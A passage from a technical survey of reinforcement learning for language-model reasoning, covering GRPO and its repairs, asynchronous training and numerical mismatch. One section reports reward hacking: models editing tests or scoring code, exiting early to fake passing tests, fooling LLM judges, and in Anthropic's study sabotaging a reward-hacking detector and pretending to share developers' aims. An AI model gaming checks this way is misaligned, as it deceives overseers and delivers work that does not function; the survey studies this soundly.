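Information credit also has to be tuned for each task. In a second task, choosing the dose of an anticoagulant, the best strategy asked 2.8 questions. The policy asked 1.2 with $\lambda=0.03$, 2.7 with $\lambda=0.1$ and 4.1 with $\lambda=0.2$, the value that had worked for diagnosis. The setting that came closest to the best strategy's number of questions didn't give the highest reward, because questions could improve the decision only slightly in this task.

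In a third task, reviewing repeat prescriptions, the policy had first learned a careful procedure from worked examples. Both versions of GRPO then raised the average reward, from 0.32 to 0.43 and 0.42, by making the policy ask fewer questions, but the average on high-risk cases fell from 0.20 to 0.03 and 0.04. Step-by-step credit therefore doesn't always fix a bad outcome reward. Murphy and Saenz recommend checking before training whether asking questions can improve the decision and whether the starting policy ever produces the desired behaviour, though passing both checks doesn't guarantee success.

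### Rules against neural reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for using only rules to reward reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers had observed that policies learn to exploit neural reward models during large-scale training, whether those models score outcomes or steps. Retraining a reward model to counter this also takes a lot of computation and complicates the training procedure.

DeepSeek did use neural reward models for general requests, which no rule can score. One was trained to score helpfulness on 66,000 response pairs judged by an earlier DeepSeek model, and another to score safety on 106,000 prompts with labelled responses. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last training stage, because longer training with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. This fits the measurements of Gao and colleagues, in which the gold score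 rises and then falls.

Policies exploit rules and checkers too. The simplest weakness is a false positive, a wrong answer that passes. Suppose a checker accepts 2% of wrong answers, and the policy solves a hard question once in 100 attempts. Of every 10,000 answers, 100 are right and pass, and 198 are wrong and pass, so about two thirds of the rewarded answers are wrong. If the policy were right half the time, only about 2% of the rewarded answers would be wrong. GRPO makes the problem worse because it gives a large advantage to an answer that is the only one in its group to pass. Verifiers based on language models have other weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some accepted a response that contained only a colon, or only an opening such as "Thought process:".

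Unit tests are also less reliable if the program being tested can change them. GenProg, an early automatic program-repair system, once deleted the file of expected output that a test compared against, and the test then passed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that recent language models modified tests and scoring code, or found a stored reference answer and returned it. Metrics can also mislead without tampering. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), reinforcement learning raised BLEU scores, but human raters saw no improvement in the translations.

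Rules are still less risky than neural reward models. An engineer who finds a flaw in a test can usually fix it in an afternoon, while a neural reward model may have too many weaknesses to list. But someone has to notice the flaw first, and during training the only visible sign may be a rising reward.

A model that learns to exploit tests can also behave worse in other tasks. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) gave a pre-trained model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments that the researchers knew to be exploitable. One trick was to end the program early with a code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to pass. As the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of other behaviour, cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When asked to help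 write a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but the problem persisted in tasks where it acted on its own. The researchers had given the model knowledge of cheating and chosen weak environments, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. Exploits can also reach real systems. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

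One remedy in Anthropic's study was to tell the model in the training prompt that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. A plausible explanation is that the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being the kind of system that deceives people. The new prompt does not fix the coding reward, so developers still have to repair the tests if they want working programs.

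## GRPO at large scale and the repairs to its loss (2025–2026)

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and many research groups then tried to reproduce its training. The policy started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a *mixture-of-experts* model with 671 billion parameters. Such a model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, so DeepSeek-V3-Base uses only 37 billion parameters per token. To train R1-Zero, the version without supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek ran 10,400 GRPO updates. Each update used 32 questions with 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The length limit was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and 65,536 after that. Accuracy and answer length both jumped when the limit rose.

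The run took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs. *DeepSeek-R1* reports this as 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The later R1 model and its fine-tuning data brought the total to 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000. These figures exclude the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3-Base and the preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

At this size, training without a critic saves a lot of memory. By the earlier estimate of 16 bytes per trained parameter, the policy takes about 10.7 terabytes, and a critic of the same size would double that. DeepSeek also argues that critics are hard to train on long reasoning because the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial answer predicts the final reward poorly.

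DeepSeek compared GRPO directly with PPO on the MATH benchmark, using a much smaller model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's λ was 0.95, the usual default, but came close to it when λ was 1. This is evidence that GRPO needs fewer computing resources and is easier to tune, but not that it trains better policies.

Reproducing the result was difficult. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and reached 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same model, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *DAPO*. Researchers then looked for faults in the GRPO loss. Without its KL term, GRPO maximises

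$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of its token $t$. The average runs over questions and over the groups of $k$ answers.

Unlike the run in *DeepSeekMath*, R1-Zero's training made several updates with each batch of answers. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 minibatches and made one update with each. By the last minibatch, the weights had changed 15 times since the answers were generated, so the ratios and the clip affected the result.

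### Dividing by length and by the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trace two biases to the divisions in the formula. The first comes from $1/|y_i|$, which spreads an answer's advantage over its tokens. Suppose four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the three wrong ones have 1,000, 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. The wrong answers have the same advantage, but each token of the longest is penalized only a fifth as much as a token of the other two. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it reinforces short right answers more than long ones.

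The second bias comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers get the same reward. A question that the policy gets right 15 times out of 16 gets as much weight as one it gets right once, so easy questions gain as much as hard ones, though there may be good reasons to favour the hard ones.

The repair, called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions:

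$$J_{\text{Dr}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1k\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big],\qquad A_i=R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_k)$$

Here $L$ is a constant, such as the maximum answer length. The rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 now give advantages of 0.75 and −0.25, in the same proportion as RLOO's, and every token of a wrong answer gets the same push whatever the answer's length. (One equation in the paper's appendix still divides by the standard deviation, although the derivation concludes that it should go.)

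The length bias also appears in PPO implementations. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source ones, and all of them divided the loss by the answer's length, although the PPO objective does not. They suspect the practice comes from pre-training, where developers pack text into fixed-length sequences and the same division is harmless.

In their main comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with each loss. Rewards rose similarly, but GRPO's answers kept getting longer after the reward began to level off. With Dr. GRPO, the length stabilised, and wrong answers on five test sets were substantially shorter. Dr. GRPO thus wasted fewer tokens at about the same accuracy. Some of the growth in answer length that people had taken as a sign of better reasoning may therefore come from the loss.

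Training with Dr. GRPO also brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 43.3% on AIME 2024 in 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. There was no matching run with GRPO, so this result is little evidence about the effect of changing the loss. The choice of base model also complicates such results. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.9% on five mathematics benchmarks with DeepSeek's prompt template and 33.1% with no template. Training brought it to about 40% from either starting point. A study that used DeepSeek's template could therefore report a gain of about 32 points, even though removing the template would raise the score by about 25 points without any training.

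### Entropy collapse and wasted groups

Yu and colleagues saw a different problem, *entropy collapse*, in their first GRPO runs. The policy's *entropy*, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell quickly. Some groups then contained 16 nearly identical answers, which left little to compare.

DAPO attributes entropy collapse partly to the upper clip. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with probability 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach, while a token with probability 0.01 hits its limit at 0.012. Common tokens can therefore become almost certain within one batch of rollouts, but rare ones rise slowly. If each batch takes a token just to its limit, going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 22 batches. DAPO raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, which cuts this to 16. It keeps the lower limit at 0.8, because a looser one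 could push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

DeepSeek had used a much wider clip range in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, setting $\varepsilon$ to 10. A token with probability 0.01 could then rise to 0.11 before the clip applied, and the lower limit had no effect because a probability ratio can't be negative. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a smaller value cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a larger one could make training unstable.

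The second change in DAPO, *dynamic sampling*, discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps generating until the batch is full. The answers in such a group all get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Entirely correct groups become more common as the policy improves. If it answers a question correctly 95% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 will be entirely correct.

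The third change is to the averaging. DAPO maximises

$$J_{\text{DAPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)\Big]$$

using only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Descriptions of this loss disagree about whether it averages by token or by question. In the original formula, the sum over tokens covers one question's group and lies inside the average over questions. All tokens in a group therefore have equal weight, and so do all questions. Suppose one question's answers total 2,000 tokens and another's 20,000. Each question gets half the weight, whereas an average over every token in the batch would give the second 91%. Dr. GRPO's constant divisor also favours the second question by ten to one. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of this kind of training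 on several base models, uses the same averaging within a group as DAPO.

The last change concerns answers that reach the length limit. A flat penalty on these answers adds noise, because it can punish sound reasoning just for being long. Yu and colleagues first excluded them from the loss, then added a penalty that grows gradually from zero at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480. A right answer normally earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5.

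They added the changes one after another to Qwen2.5-32B and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem:

| Training method | AIME 2024, % |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + excluding answers cut off by the limit | 36 |
| + higher upper clip | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + averaging over the group's tokens | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |
| DeepSeek's run on the same model | 47 |

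The changes clearly helped in combination, but the table is weaker evidence for the effect of each one. The gain from a change can depend on which others are already in place, and Yu and colleagues tried only one order. AIME 2024 also has just 30 problems, so a difference of one or two points means little. The new averaging added only one point, but they kept it because training was steadier with it and answer length grew more healthily.

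DAPO also needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run, though that count leaves out the answers that dynamic sampling generates and discards. Yu and colleagues argue that these extra answers add little time, because the longest answers determine how long generation takes. They also found that training reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling.

### One ratio for the whole answer

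*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, questions the use of importance ratios for single tokens. These ratios correct the update only on average over many samples, but GRPO has just one sampled token at each position in an answer. The paper argues that GRPO's ratio therefore adds noise instead of correcting the update, and that the noise accumulates over long answers. The team reports that this could make a run collapse, and that going back to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the settings often did not fix the problem.

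Their method, GSPO, computes one ratio per answer, from the probabilities of the complete text:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\log\rho_{i,t}\Big)$$

$$J_{\text{GSPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1k\sum_i\min\big(s_iA_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)\Big]$$

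The advantage is the same as in GRPO. The exponent $1/|y_i|$ makes $s_i$ the geometric mean of the token ratios, so the same clipping limits can be used for short and long answers. If half the tokens have become 5% more likely and the other half less likely by the same factor, $s_i$ is exactly 1. GRPO would weight those tokens at 1.05 and about 0.95, while GSPO weights them all equally.

Because such changes cancel out, $s_i$ stays very close to 1 and the limits must be tight. Zheng and colleagues set them at 0.9997 and 1.0004. The upper limit still allows a 5,000-token answer to become 7.4 times as likely. If an answer has a positive advantage and its $s_i$ exceeds the upper limit, it contributes no gradient.

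The noise is worst in mixture-of-experts models. In the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same answer changed after each update. Different parts of the network then processed the same token, so the token's ratio could swing widely. The team's earlier remedy, *Routing Replay*, recorded which experts the old policy had used and forced the current policy to reuse them when computing the ratios. This took extra memory and communication, and GRPO needed it to train properly, but GSPO did not.

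The team trained a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO and GSPO, using Routing Replay and carefully tuned clip limits for GRPO. For the same compute, GSPO did better on AIME 2024 and on the programming benchmarks LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. The paper shows these results as training curves, without a table of final scores. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens because it drops whole answers, but it still improved the model faster. Qwen then used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

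GSPO's benefit may come from its clip, which drops answers whose probability has drifted too far, rather than from the more accurate sampling correction that its developers credit. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same model on mathematics with and without the weight $s_i$, clipping whole answers in both cases, and the two learning curves mostly overlapped. This is unsurprising, since multiplying a gradient by a weight such as 1.0003 hardly changes it. The experiment is preliminary, but its result and the size of the weights fit the clipping explanation better.

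Treating each answer as a unit also has drawbacks. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a shared ratio hides differences between tokens and that tight limits can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) argues that in long reasoning, a single ratio also ignores the separate stages of a solution. Zheng and colleagues offer a variant, GSPO-token, that accepts a different advantage for each token, which could help in tasks with several turns. GSPO is still used for such tasks. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents trained in several stages, uses it as the only reinforcement learning algorithm.

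### Keeping the gradient of rare tokens

Clipping has another drawback when each batch is used for 16 updates. A rare token in a right answer can reach its clipping limit after the first update or two, and then it contributes nothing to the remaining updates. Such tokens can be important. For example, R1-Zero almost never wrote "wait" early in training, but after step 8,000 it often used the word when rechecking its reasoning.

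CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), limits the weight of a token without removing its gradient:

$$J_{\text{CISPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_i\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\Big]$$

The stop-gradient operator sg treats the clipped ratio as a constant, so the gradient comes only from the log-probability. The result is the plain policy gradient with a bounded weight on each token. As Lambert explains, truncating the weights adds some bias but lowers the variance. The method also loses part of PPO's protection, because it keeps pushing a token's probability in the same direction after the ratio passes its limit. *MiniMax-M1* therefore describes a more general loss with an optional mask that restores PPO's cut-off.

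MiniMax tested CISPO on Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO's training questions. On AIME 2024, it scored higher than GRPO and DAPO after the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO's accuracy in half the steps. As with the claim for DAPO, the number of steps is a rough measure of the compute used.

Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization, or SAPO, which the Qwen team proposed in late 2025, avoids a sharp limit altogether. It replaces the clipped term in the GRPO loss with $f(\rho_{i,t})A_i$, where

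$$f(\rho)=\frac{4}{\tau}\,\sigma\big(\tau(\rho-1)\big)$$

and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. A token's gradient then has the weight $4\rho\,p(1-p)$, with $p=\sigma(\tau(\rho-1))$. The weight is 1 when the ratio is 1 and fades smoothly when the ratio becomes very large. A larger $\tau$ makes it fade sooner, and SAPO uses a larger value for negative advantages. Lowering the probability of one token raises those of thousands of others, most of them unsuitable, so these updates are more likely to destabilise training.

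The table compares the weights for a token with a positive advantage, assuming an upper limit of 1.2 for GRPO and 1.28 for DAPO and CISPO, and $\tau=1$ for SAPO.

| Importance ratio | GRPO | DAPO | CISPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.35 |

### Limiting divergence instead of the ratio

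All these rules depend on probability ratios, which are a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. As a result, clipping tightly limits harmless changes to unlikely tokens but allows large changes to likely ones. Under the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, a change of 0.002. A token with probability 0.9 can fall to 0.72, a change of 0.18, which is 90 times as large.

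Methods proposed in 2026 limit the divergence between the old and current distributions over the next token. One way to write such a rule is as a mask on each token's gradient:

$$M_{i,t}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } D_{i,t}>\delta \text{ and } A_i(\rho_{i,t}-1)>0\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The second condition makes the rule one-sided, like PPO's clip. $D_{i,t}$ can be the KL divergence or the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Computing either exactly requires storing the old probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, which takes too much memory for long answers. A substitute that needs much less memory is the change in the sampled token's probability, $|\pi_\theta-\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}|$, which is never more than the total variation distance. With $\delta$ at 0.05, a token with probability 0.01 could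 rise to 0.06, six times its old value, while one at 0.9 could fall only to 0.85.

This addresses the problem more directly than DAPO's higher limit, because it allows rare tokens large relative changes without loosening the limit on common ones. But the substitute can miss a large change if probability moves between tokens that the policy didn't sample.

### Whether to keep the KL penalty

Many recipes for training reasoning have dropped the KL penalty. Yu and colleagues argue that a policy has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, so a penalty on that distance is unnecessary. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty is useful with a learned reward model because it keeps the policy near answers that the model can score accurately, but a program that checks the final answer is equally accurate wherever the policy goes. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and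 computation that the reference model needs.

DeepSeek kept a weak penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates. The penalty then restrains sudden changes but not the total distance, since it never measures more than 400 updates of movement. DeepSeek also put it directly in the loss, where its estimate for a token is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

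This expression is never negative. Its first term averages 1 over tokens sampled from $\pi_\theta$, so the whole expression averages to the KL divergence. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that PPO's per-token KL penalty also penalises longer responses, which could prevent a model from learning to reason at greater length.

The case for removing the KL penalty depends on the reward covering everything that matters. R1-Zero's reward ignored language mixing, and DeepSeek's weak penalty didn't prevent it, though a fixed reference model might have done so. The case is even weaker for domain rewards that rely on a learned model. When DeepSeek trained with its helpfulness reward model, the reward could keep rising while Codeforces performance fell.

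The dispute remains unsettled because neither Yu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured the effect of removing the penalty. The first group's table has no row for it, and the second group left it out of all their runs. *SimpleRL-Zoo* keeps the penalty in its training loss. If Gao and colleagues' result for learned rewards holds more widely, a fixed penalty works much like stopping early, and a team without one can get similar protection by deciding when to stop from a trusted score that training doesn't optimise.

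## Faster generation, stale data and numerical mismatch (2024–2026)

DAPO, GSPO and CISPO change how a policy learns from its answers, but generating those answers takes most of the training time. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 32-billion-parameter models trained with GRPO. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, generation took 84% of the time for a code model and 91% for a mathematics model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, generation took over 95%.

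Generation is slow because a model writes one token at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Generating many answers at once produces more tokens per second because each read of the weights serves all of them. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It took 15.4 milliseconds to generate one token for a single answer and 24.4 milliseconds to generate one token for each of 128 answers, so the larger batch produced about 80 times as many tokens per second.

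### Waiting for the last answer

The benefit of a large batch disappears as the shorter answers finish. In a *synchronous* system, training starts only when every answer in the batch is complete. *RollPacker* (2025) found that three quarters of answers had fewer than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached 16,000. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the system spent 46% to 82% of its generation time on one last answer. Each processor's useful work fell from 13.7 trillion to 0.11 trillion operations per second.

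Some systems reduce this waste without changing the training data. Zhao and colleagues spread the model over more processors once only a few answers remain. Going from two processors to eight cuts the time per token for a single answer from 15.4 to 9.6 milliseconds, but slows a batch of 128. Switching at the right moment shortened a training iteration by up to 27%.

He et al. instead reuse old answers. Training usually returns to the same prompts many times, and 75% to 95% of the tokens in a new answer can come from the previous one. Their system proposes several old tokens at once, and the policy accepts or rejects them in a single pass. This is called *speculative decoding*, and it leaves the policy's distribution unchanged. They report speed-ups of up to 2.6 times. *BubbleSpec* (2026) uses idle processors to generate the proposed tokens. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) overlaps generation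 with training but still trains only on answers from the current policy.

### Timelines and staleness

Other systems save time by training on slightly older answers. An answer's *staleness* is the number of updates between the policy that wrote it and the policy being trained.

Suppose one machine generates answers and another trains the policy. In each batch, one answer takes four minutes to generate and the rest take two. An update takes two minutes, and the first machine can generate two batches together in the same time as one.

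| System | Machine | 0–2 min | 2–4 | 4–6 | 6–8 | 8–10 | 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Generator | batch 1 | last answer | idle | batch 2 | last answer | idle |
| | Trainer | idle | idle | update 1 | idle | idle | update 2 |
| Large batch, two updates | Generator | batches 1, 2 | last answers | idle | idle | batches 3, 4 | last answers |
| | Trainer | idle | idle | update 1 | update 2 | idle | idle |
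| Asynchronous | Generator | batch 1 | last answer | batch 2 | last answer | batch 3 | last answer |
| | Trainer | idle | idle | update 1 | idle | update 2 | idle |
| PipelineRL | Generator | busy | busy | busy | busy | busy | busy |
| | Trainer | idle | update 1 | update 2 | update 3 | update 4 | update 5 |

Once running, the synchronous system makes an update every six minutes. Splitting a large batch or training asynchronously reduces this to four minutes, with data at most one update old. PipelineRL makes an update every two minutes, and parts of its longest answers are two updates old. Many synchronous systems use the same processors for generation and training, which removes the trainer's idle time, but they still wait for the last answer to finish.

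Splitting a large batch into minibatches is the simplest change, and DeepSeek did this to train R1-Zero. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a summariser with PPO and varied the number of minibatches from 1 to 64. Two minibatches worked about as well as one, but more than two lowered the win rate, as measured by a gold reward model. Stale data slowed progress without changing the trade-off between win rate and distance from the starting policy.

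### Asynchronous RLHF

Noukhovitch and colleagues then ran generation and training on separate processors. While some processors train on one batch, others generate the next with the weights they already have, so every batch after the first comes from weights that are one update behind. Each group can therefore use software designed for its task. In their test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the inference library vLLM generated text 12 times as fast as a common training library.

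"Asynchronous RLHF" used online DPO, which samples two answers, ranks them with a reward model and applies the DPO loss to the pair. Online DPO tolerated stale data better than PPO or RLOO, and larger policies tolerated it better than small ones. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, asynchronous training took 38% less time than synchronous training, and both chatbots had a win rate of 57.2%. On GSM8K, asynchronous training of a 1-billion-parameter model took 129 minutes instead of 218, and the model scored 52.6% instead of 52.2%. These gains correspond to speed increases of 62% and 69%. The paper reports them as 38% and 68% faster, but its first figure is the reduction in training time.

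The synchronous chatbot run left its training processors idle during generation and its generating processor idle during training. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous libraries would probably be faster than their setup. The experiments show that a lag of one update need not reduce quality, but they are therefore weaker evidence about how much time a good synchronous system would save. Lambert mentions that developers could also spread a run over several data centres more easily if training can tolerate longer gaps between weight transfers.

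### New weights in the middle of an answer

Asynchronous training still wastes time if the generators wait for the last answer in each batch. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) starts a new answer whenever one finishes. After every update, the trainer sends the new weights to the generators, which pause briefly to load them and then continue the unfinished answers from the token where they stopped.

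Different versions of the policy therefore write different parts of a long answer. If a four-minute answer begins at minute 4 in the timeline, the policy after update 1 writes the first half and the policy after update 2 writes the second. The trainer uses the answer for update 4, when the first half is two updates old and the second is one update old. The generator also keeps the attention keys and values that older weights computed for earlier tokens. Recomputing them takes time, and in Piché and colleagues' tests it brought the generator's distribution only slightly closer to that of the current policy.

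PipelineRL trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with 128 H100 processors, using 48 for generation and 80 for training. It reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional system that made 32 updates from each large batch. The conventional system diverged with 64 updates, so it couldn't catch up by using larger batches. However, its speed was estimated from smaller runs, so the factor of two wasn't measured directly at full scale. The gain also depends on answers having very different lengths.

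Some of PipelineRL's tokens were about 50 updates old, more than in any of the conventional runs. Piché and colleagues measured the effect with the *effective sample size* of the importance ratios $w_i$:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{N\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all $N$ ratios are 1, the result is 1. If 99 tokens have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 50, the result falls to 0.09, so the hundred tokens provide about as much information as nine fresh ones. PipelineRL stayed close to the value for a conventional system with eight updates per batch. The age of the oldest token is therefore a poor measure of how stale a batch is.

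### How much staleness is safe

*DORA* (2026) describes an asynchronous system that allows answers to be at most three updates old. In its logs, 58.9% of fresh answers were correct, compared with 55.6% of those one update old. The gap arose because hard questions take longer to answer, so their answers more often span an update. Among questions of equal difficulty, the two groups were correct equally often, but this comparison doesn't measure whether a policy learns as much from stale answers.

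*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that at larger lags, a few answers with very large importance ratios dominated the updates, and that a falling effective sample size predicted noisy updates. Its method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and uses a baseline chosen to reduce variance. The paper reports stable training with answers up to 128 steps old.

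Answers also become stale after they are complete, while they wait for the trainer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates this waiting time from the lag that builds up during generation, and uses the distinction to decide which answers to discard. It reports that this filtering gives better validation performance than unfiltered asynchronous training and keeps most of the time that asynchronous training saves.

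The reported speed-ups are hard to compare because the baselines differ. For example, *Relax* (2026) reports a training speed-up of up to 2.77× for AReaL, a fully asynchronous system, while PipelineRL's twofold speed-up is over a system that already made 32 updates per batch.

### Collapses that staleness didn't explain

Even rollouts with zero staleness can come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained. The generation software and the training software compute slightly different token probabilities from the same weights, which is called the *training–inference mismatch*. In 2025, several groups, including Yao and colleagues and the team behind IcePop (a method for training large reasoning models), traced collapses in reward to this mismatch.

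*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests this explanation through comparisons with VeXact, a reference system without the mismatch, and finds that the mismatch alone is a significant trigger of collapse. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between growing mismatch and falling reward, since a failing policy could also increase the mismatch.

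*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) lists several causes of numerical mismatch between the generation and training programs. The two programs may use different number formats or contain different bugs. Even correct programs can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In a 4-bit format, for example, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3, while 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2. The order often differs because generation processes one token at a time and training processes many in parallel.

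Write $\mu$ for the probabilities from the generation software and $\pi$ for those from the training software. The full importance ratio then has two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}}_{\text{policy change}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

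If the training software recomputes the old probabilities, the second factor drops out of the loss. The ratio then starts at 1 even though the answers came from $\mu$, which hides the error without correcting it. Using the generator's stored probabilities instead includes the mismatch in the ratio, but PPO's clip then treats rounding errors as changes in the policy. The diagnostic study examines collapses under both arrangements.

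The same absolute error changes the probability ratio more for a rare token. If the two programs give a rare token probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, the ratio is 2, while for a common token at 0.501 and 0.500 it is 1.002.

Errors also multiply over a complete answer, because its probability ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each token's ratio has a random error of 1%, most of the errors cancel over 10,000 tokens, and the ratio for the whole answer is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. A constant error of only 0.1% doesn't cancel, and it changes the answer's ratio by a factor of about 22,000. GRPO avoids this product by using a separate ratio for each token, but it doesn't correct for differences in the probability of the preceding text.

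Mixture-of-experts models can turn a tiny rounding error into a large one. A *router* in each layer scores the experts and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones. If two experts score 0.3001 and 0.2999, a rounding difference can reverse their order and send the token to a different expert. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the mismatch as particularly severe in these models, where it can destabilize training or make it collapse.

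### Making the two programs agree

The most direct remedy is to run the same calculations in the same order on both sides. This requires *batch-invariant* code, whose results don't depend on how many tokens it processes together. When both sides use identical code and number formats, this approach removes the numerical mismatch but not the staleness. According to Marek and Ryabinin, it takes extensive engineering and uses the processors less efficiently.

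Another option, which takes less compute, is to use a more precise number format. Between 1 and 2, values in BF16, the usual 16-bit format, are 1/128 apart, while values in FP16 are 1/1,024 apart. Marek and Ryabinin cite work from 2025 in which switching both programs to FP16 greatly reduced the mismatch without eliminating it. FP16 covers a much smaller range, so very small gradients can round to zero unless the software rescales them. Some teams use 32-bit numbers only for the final layer, which produces the token probabilities.

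For mixture-of-experts models, the generator can record which experts it chose, and the trainer can use the same ones. This removes differences in routing, but not the rounding errors inside each expert. Qwen's Routing Replay was similar but copied the choices of an older policy. Marek and Ryabinin recommend replaying the generator's choices, although they didn't do so in their experiments.

### Correcting the gradient instead

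Other remedies reduce the mismatch's effect without removing the mismatch itself. *Truncated importance sampling* multiplies each token's gradient by its importance ratio, capped at a value such as 2. As with CISPO, the cap reduces noise but adds some bias.

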